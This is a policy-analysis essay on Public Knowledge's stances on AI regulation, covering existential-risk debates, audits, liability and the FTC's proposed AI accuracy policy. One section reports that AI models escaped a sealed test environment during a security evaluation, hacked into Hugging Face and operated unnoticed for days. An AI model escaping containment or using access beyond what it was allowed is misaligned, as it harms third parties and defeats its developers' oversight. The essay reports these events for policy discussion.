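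They worried that such extreme stakes would overshadow harms that people already suffer or soon will, such as biased decisions, leaks of personal data and disinformation. They wrote that long-term risks "cannot be the only priority". They also thought that work on present harms would help with future ones, because the government would learn how the technology behaves.

They did not say why they considered the probability low. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher saw a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction. Few governments would tolerate a 5 percent risk of losing a single city, even though 5 percent is low in everyday terms.

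### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about extinction from AI distract people from its immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 participants. Some participants read five news items that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read five about immediate harms such as bias, or five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the tone the same across subjects.

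Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The table gives the main effects of reading the existential-risk items. The last column corrects for the large number of tests, because a few will look significant by chance.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Effect | Significant after correction? |
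|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February, 3,000 in the US | +0.28 on a 5-point scale | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June, 4,800 in the US | +0.25 on a 5-point scale | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | +0.18 on a 5-point scale | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | June | +0.12 on a 5-point scale | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | May, 3,000 in the US and UK | −0.42 on a 10-point scale | Narrowly not |
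| Impact of immediate harm | June | +0.11 on a 10-point scale | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | +0.36 on a 10-point scale | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | June | +0.07 on a 10-point scale | No |

Only the May result for impact suggests distraction, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it, though the June experiment had no British participants. People in June also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. Gilardi said in the University of Zurich press release that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'", and Public Knowledge had told the White House something similar.

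But the experiments measured opinions just after people read five short items, while Garcia and his colleagues were worried about what officials spend their time and money on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

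The other evidence is mostly anecdotal. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, argues that technology executives talk about apocalypse as a misdirection. Yet he describes a meeting with a New Jersey congresswoman where his neighbors asked about both the resources data centers use and machines taking over the world. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found that campaigns centered on existential risk had not produced sustained public mobilization. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares a London protest against extinction risk that drew about 300 people with a petition against one Pennsylvania data center that collected more than 1,800 signatures. Signing a petition takes less effort than marching, so the comparison exaggerates the gap. Still, warnings of extinction do not seem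 to have monopolized the public's attention.

### AI agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment during a security evaluation, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026). The models hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source models. Anthropic also disclosed hacking incidents from its own tests. Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) states that the OpenAI system was active outside its test environment for about four days, and that the company did not notice the intrusion for a week. In September, Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026) complained that neither company had been open enough about what happened.

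In its July 2023 comments, Public Knowledge separates "ongoing, tangible, and imminent harms" from unlikely catastrophes. These incidents fit both descriptions. Hugging Face suffered an ordinary present harm, a break-in, but the cause was a system acting outside its developer's control, which is how many catastrophe scenarios begin. The incidents do not show that extinction is likely, since the OpenAI agents were pursuing an assigned task and the companies contained the damage, but they make it much harder to treat loss of control as a problem for later. The group's advice to work on present and future risks together is therefore more convincing than its distinction between them.

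The incidents also strengthen the case for a central regulator, because no sector-specific regulator was clearly responsible. Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and wrote that it may have broken state and federal law, as MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reported. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's office, which joined them, said the coalition faulted the company for failing to test its technology responsibly. Existing law may well apply, but only after the damage is done. The regulator Garcia proposed would have had power over AI development and could have set rules for containing models during tests.

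His idea of judging risk by context helps less here. HUD can assess tenant-screening software because landlords use it for a known purpose, but the two OpenAI models were being tested, and one was unreleased. Lawmakers have begun to classify AI by what a model can do instead of where people use it. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, describes one such bill, a national "risk-based" framework for advanced models. In the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), Michelle Lopes Maldonado warns that lawmakers can define "frontier models" too broadly or too narrowly, which is also the difficulty with a list of sensitive domains. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would avoid this problem by regulating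 large AI developers as companies, which would cover what happens inside their laboratories.

### What Public Knowledge has said since

The group's requests became milder after the administration changed in 2025. That March, Garcia (2025) asked the Trump White House for open-source AI, public computing infrastructure and transparency standards developed through voluntary, consensus-driven processes, but not for an AI regulator. In 2023 he and his colleagues had written that oversight "cannot be voluntary". The audience probably explains much of the difference, because a month later Feld and Macpherson proposed putting AI under the platform commission.

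Garcia took some long-term safety work seriously in 2025 as well. In Public Knowledge's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark*, he condemned the administration's plan as a gift to powerful companies but praised its support for research on how to interpret and control AI systems. He also called evaluating national security risks critically important.

After the Hugging Face incident, the group went further and signed Public Citizen's July 31 letter, which called for a congressional investigation and binding safeguards. On September 16 it joined 19 other organizations in a letter to Senate leaders (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The signatories wrote that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They wanted the government, not AI companies, to set mandatory safety standards, and wanted states to remain free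 to exceed them.

In 2023, Public Knowledge mentioned existential risk mainly to ask that it not dominate the agenda. By September 2026, it was citing that risk as a reason to legislate, although signing a coalition letter commits a group to less than publishing its own text, and a plausible risk can still be improbable.

The signatories did not say which part of the government should set the standards. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that three senators were preparing a safety bill as the letter went out. In the House, a draft bill called the Great American AI Act would give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the center would license outside auditors to check whether developers of the most advanced models are guarding against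 catastrophe. Faegre Drinker noted a report that the White House might consider an independent regulator for AI models. The center could employ some of the specialists Clough wanted in 2018, but tenants with low screening scores would still depend on HUD.

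## Audits, liability and the dispute over the FTC's AI accuracy policy

An AI regulator would need a way to check whether companies follow its rules. In his June 2023 comments, Garcia proposed audits, certifications and tests, but only if they had the force of law. He did not want "trust seals" that merely help customers choose or reward companies for good behavior. A company that expects to fail can choose not to apply for a seal, and a seal does little for people who never chose the product, such as job applicants rejected by an employer's software.

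Garcia also wanted the government to help write the tests, because companies that write their own can pick measures they already meet. He thought audits should cover human rights, privacy, security, and diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. He recommended no particular method because he expected any method to go out of date. For example, prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into text that a language model reads, had only recently become a concern. Software that sorts people also needs different tests from software that writes. He therefore thought it was more important to have permanent expert staff who could keep the standards current.

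He named three kinds of transparency:

- explanations of a decision for the people it affects, who could then contest it;
- independent audits before a company deploys a system;
- access for regulators to the models themselves, even where trade secret or intellectual property law protects them.

### A rejected applicant and four possible culprits

Garcia divided responsibility for AI harms among data providers, model developers, deployers and end users, and generally wanted whoever caused a harm to be liable for it. Such a harm could occur if an engineering firm in Denver used software to rank 200 job applicants, interviewed only the top 20, and so passed over a well-qualified woman ranked 140th.

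| Participant | Role in this case | Liable, in Garcia's scheme, for | Likely defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data provider | Sold ten years of hiring records | Inaccurate or poorly sourced data | The records are accurate, because those employers did hire mostly men |
| Model developer | Trained a general-purpose model | Flaws in the model's design | It never offered the model for ranking people |
| Deployer | Used the records to turn the model into ranking software | Faulty implementation or unsuitable use | The bias was already in the model |
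| End user | The engineering firm, which relied on the ranking | Illegal or unethical use | It trusted the software company's claims |

An auditor can show fairly easily that the hiring software discriminates, by resubmitting a woman's application with a man's name and checking whether it ranks higher. Showing who caused the bias is much harder. The software company could tune the model again without the hiring records, but if the model had already learned the same pattern from the internet, the woman would still rank near the bottom. The data provider could then truthfully say that its records made no difference. If the records alone would also have pushed her down, the model's developer could say the same of its model.

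Garcia acknowledged that it may be unclear who is responsible for an evident harm. He wanted every participant to answer for its own part, but he proposed no rule for dividing the damages and did not say who would have to prove what. Courts sometimes let a victim collect the full amount from any one of several wrongdoers, who then dispute their shares among themselves. That would help the applicant, but it could ruin a small startup, and Garcia wanted clearer liability partly to protect startups and academic researchers. The applicant is not one of his four participants. She may not know the software exists, so she depends on the firm's duty to explain.

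### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

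The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Each company agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

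The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are a sensible response to the Hugging Face break-in. But the minimum standards are internal, and an auditor can give a company a clean report for meeting a weak standard. This is why Garcia wanted the government to help write the criteria.

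The accord may still have some legal force. In *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Zweifel-Keegan argued that the FTC can act against companies that break these commitments. A public promise to hire an auditor by a given date is specific enough for a deception case, but a promise to "aim" for a meeting probably isn't. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force that agreed the dates, so he would be enforcing an arrangement he helped make. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, still a draft, comes closer to what Garcia wanted because it would write independent verification by licensed auditors into law.

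### The FTC's case against steering

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a much broader use of its power to police deception. The proposal came from Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on December 11, 2025. The order told the FTC to explain how Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices, applies to AI models. It also told the agency to address how state laws that require changes to accurate outputs can conflict with federal law, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026). The administration's larger aim was preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. The commission, whose two Democratic members Trump had fired the year before, approved the proposal 2–0.

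The law firm Steptoe summarizes the FTC's reasoning in *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*. By marketing AI as a way to solve problems, companies tell customers, explicitly or implicitly, that it gives the best output the companies can manage. Customers believe them. The FTC cites one developer's finding that more than 90 percent of the time, people accept AI outputs without further checking. A company that deliberately steers its system toward some other goal is therefore probably deceiving its customers, whatever its motive. Ordinary mistakes don't count, and a company can protect itself by clearly disclosing the other goal, though boilerplate is unlikely to be enough. The FTC argues that federal law overrides any state law that requires a company to deceive its customers.

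The Denver firm shows why the concern is reasonable. It bought the software to find good engineers, so if the software company secretly adjusts the scores for some other purpose, the firm isn't getting what it paid for. Bilal Sayyed of TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, called the underlying problem "a genuine consumer protection concern" and supported parts of the proposal, though he thought other parts departed from the FTC's usual framework (Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*).

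Adjusting software for bias does not necessarily make it less accurate, as the National Consumer Law Center objected in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*. If the software underrates capable women, correcting it should improve its predictions, but a fixed quota for the top 20 might make them worse. The FTC would have to test each adjustment to know whether it made the software more or less accurate.

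### The free speech objection

Public Knowledge filed its objections, *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), on July 31, the last day for comments. It filed jointly with Fight for the Future, which campaigns against surveillance, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group. Bergmayer signed the comments along with Garcia, Matt Lane of Fight for the Future and Archer Amon, a legal intern at Public Knowledge. Nobody signed individually for EFF, but Noble and Tsukayama (2026) confirmed in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that EFF had joined the filing.

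The groups argue that accuracy has a clear meaning for software that makes medical diagnoses, because there are known right answers. It is harder to define for software that evaluates job applications, and they consider it incoherent for a language model as a whole, even though individual statements can be true or false. Initial training teaches a model statistical patterns in language. Developers then make it useful through further training, for instance by collecting people's preferences among its answers. Developers have to decide what to reward, so there is no neutral, unsteered version for the FTC to restore.

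They argue that the First Amendment protects these decisions, as it protected platforms' curation of posts in *Moody v. NetChoice*. They compare the proposal to an agency ordering newspapers to change their editorial practices or print a warning about their ideology. They also accuse the FTC of taking sides, since its examples of distortion are a developer who corrects "historical injustices" and a company that pursues "equity". They say a disclaimer would not solve the problem because, while the government can sometimes require a company to disclose plain facts, this disclaimer would make it announce that it puts an ideology ahead of accuracy.

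Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* points out that the FTC's legal analysis concerns what companies say about their models, although its rhetoric suggests that it plans to sue over liberal answers. The groups accept that the FTC can punish false claims about a product. Their best reply is that the FTC has not shown that companies made the claim it attributes to them. The FTC cites no survey of what users expect, and its footnotes quote companies promising different things. xAI advertises Grok as "truth-seeking", while Anthropic says it trained Claude to be "safe, accurate, and secure".

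Their claim that the policy is a prior restraint, meaning it suppresses speech in advance, is weaker. It relies on *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), in which a state commission pressured distributors to stop selling particular books. The FTC has not told any company to withdraw a particular answer.

### Can a policy statement override state law?

A policy statement explains how an agency reads the law, and courts can disagree. The groups argue that the FTC cannot use one to preempt a state law. This kind of preemption applies only if a company cannot obey both the federal and state laws, or if the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do.

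The FTC's main example is Colorado's revised AI law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. Developers will have to supply documentation and deployers will have to notify the people affected, but neither duty requires anyone to lie. The law also partly resolves Garcia's question about liability by allocating fault in discrimination suits and limiting a developer's liability to uses it intended, advertised or otherwise agreed to. The developer in the Denver case would probably avoid liability if it had never offered its model for hiring.

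The Colorado law allocates fault under existing discrimination law, and federal law also bans job discrimination. If the FTC argued that the threat of discrimination suits pushes companies to adjust their outputs even without a clause ordering them to, its reasoning would imply that federal civil rights law also pushes companies to deceive their customers.

The groups argue that a policy statement can't create new duties, and they cite a case that Public Knowledge helped to start. In 2005, the FCC adopted a policy statement on open internet principles. Public Knowledge and another group, Free Press, complained that Comcast was interfering with file-sharing, and in 2008 the FCC ruled against Comcast. A federal appeals court threw out the order in 2010 because the FCC had not tied it to a responsibility that Congress had given the agency. Public Knowledge sided with the FCC in that case, but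 the defeat supports its later call for a statute with explicit powers.

The groups think a formal rule would also fail, because Congress never clearly gave the FTC power over the content of AI outputs and an executive order can't supply that power. They note that the December order separately asked for legislation to preempt state laws, which would have been unnecessary if a policy statement could preempt them. They want the FTC to withdraw the proposal, or at least to say that it displaces no state law by itself.

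Public Knowledge does not oppose all preemption. The platform commission Feld proposed could have displaced individual state laws if it justified doing so, and the joint filing accepts that Congress can give an agency such power. In 2023 Garcia also saw value in uniform national requirements, the usual business argument for preemption. But by September 2026, Public Knowledge was asking Congress for federal safety standards that states could exceed.

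### Pressure without a lawsuit

The third objection concerns jawboning, in which officials use threats to get what they cannot lawfully order. The FTC concedes that the line between bias and legitimate design "may be difficult to draw". An investigation is expensive even for a company that would win in court, so a developer may change its model to avoid one.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF expect the FTC to favor some companies over others. In 2025, xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. The FTC took no action, and the Defense Department soon awarded xAI a $200 million contract. Trump, by contrast, called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered agencies to stop using its technology. The groups see the same favoritism in how the FTC treats states. It singled out Colorado, although thirty states, many of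 them conservative, have laws on election deepfakes that may also require companies to alter outputs.

The FTC itself did not take the steps against Anthropic that the groups describe, so those steps are better evidence of the administration's motives than of the commission's conduct. After *Slaughter*, however, the president can fire a commissioner who refuses to act on those motives.

### The disclosures the groups would accept

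The groups suggest three kinds of disclosure that might survive a constitutional challenge. One is a model card, which would list technical facts about a model, much as a nutrition label does for food. Many developers already publish model cards, but in no standard format. Another is the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a user types anything. Companies could reveal it without having to profess any belief, because the instructions already exist in writing. In a 2026 study the groups cite, 89 percent of participants supported some transparency of this kind.

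They are more cautious about benchmarks, which are standardized tests of a model's performance. They think many are too unreliable for the government to require today, though companies could use them to back up advertising claims.

Reading system prompts would only partly address the FTC's concern. The agency worries about companies that train a model "surreptitiously" to distort its answers, and a prompt does not show how a model was trained. The Denver software's prompt might contain only an instruction to rank applicants by relevant experience. To find the bias, someone would have to test the software or examine the model, as Garcia proposed in 2023.

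### What the FTC has done since

The Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal at the end of August, and there was no sign of a final version by early December. The agency has instead turned to the summer's security incidents. According to Zweifel-Keegan, it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The investigation reportedly covers safety controls, consumer data and agents that operated outside their test environments. The groups had predicted that the FTC would use the accuracy policy against Anthropic, but this investigation concerns what AI systems did, and OpenAI faces the same questions.

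Ferguson said in September that it was too early for new AI laws, and that companies should not blame an AI agent for carrying out instructions. In 2024 he had opposed a settlement with Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, because he did not think a developer should be held responsible for its customers' deception. The FTC canceled that settlement in 2025. His views on both points are close to those of Garcia, who would hold users responsible for misuse and companies for their own mistakes.

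### Regulating conduct and regulating speech

Public Knowledge can consistently want a strong regulator and oppose the FTC's policy, because it has asked Congress to create new powers, while the FTC is claiming powers that Congress did not give it. The groups say they would object just as much if a future commission policed models' output on climate science or vaccines.

Bergmayer and Public Knowledge would let the FTC regulate AI companies' "data practices, security representations, billing, and marketing claims", but not the content of their systems' output. They also defend state rules on how landlords, employers and lenders use automated tools. The Denver ranking of job applicants is conduct because it determines who gets an interview, while a chatbot's account of colonial history is speech.

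Liability is less clear when a chatbot tells a patient to take the wrong dose. Garcia's liability scheme would make someone pay, but the joint filing compares AI systems to books, and American courts rarely hold publishers liable for dangerous errors. In 1991, a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two mushroom pickers who became critically ill after relying on a published guide. An AI company sued by the patient could make the same comparison in its defense.

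Garcia's proposed audits raise a similar problem. In 2023 he wanted the government to help write audit criteria that included diversity and equity. Such criteria can measure how hiring software treats people, but applied to a chatbot's political answers, they would let officials favor a viewpoint, which is what he and Bergmayer now accuse the FTC of doing. The two positions are consistent only if equity audits apply to decisions about people and not to a chatbot's opinions, a limit Garcia did not set in 2023.

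Public Knowledge's platform proposals may run into the same difficulty. The joint filing cites *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), where a court held that the First Amendment protected a search engine's choice of results. A dominant store could cite that decision to defend ranking its own batteries first. Public Knowledge could answer that a ban on self-preferencing concerns the sale of goods and applies regardless of the views a ranking expresses, but it would be arguing against a precedent it had relied on.
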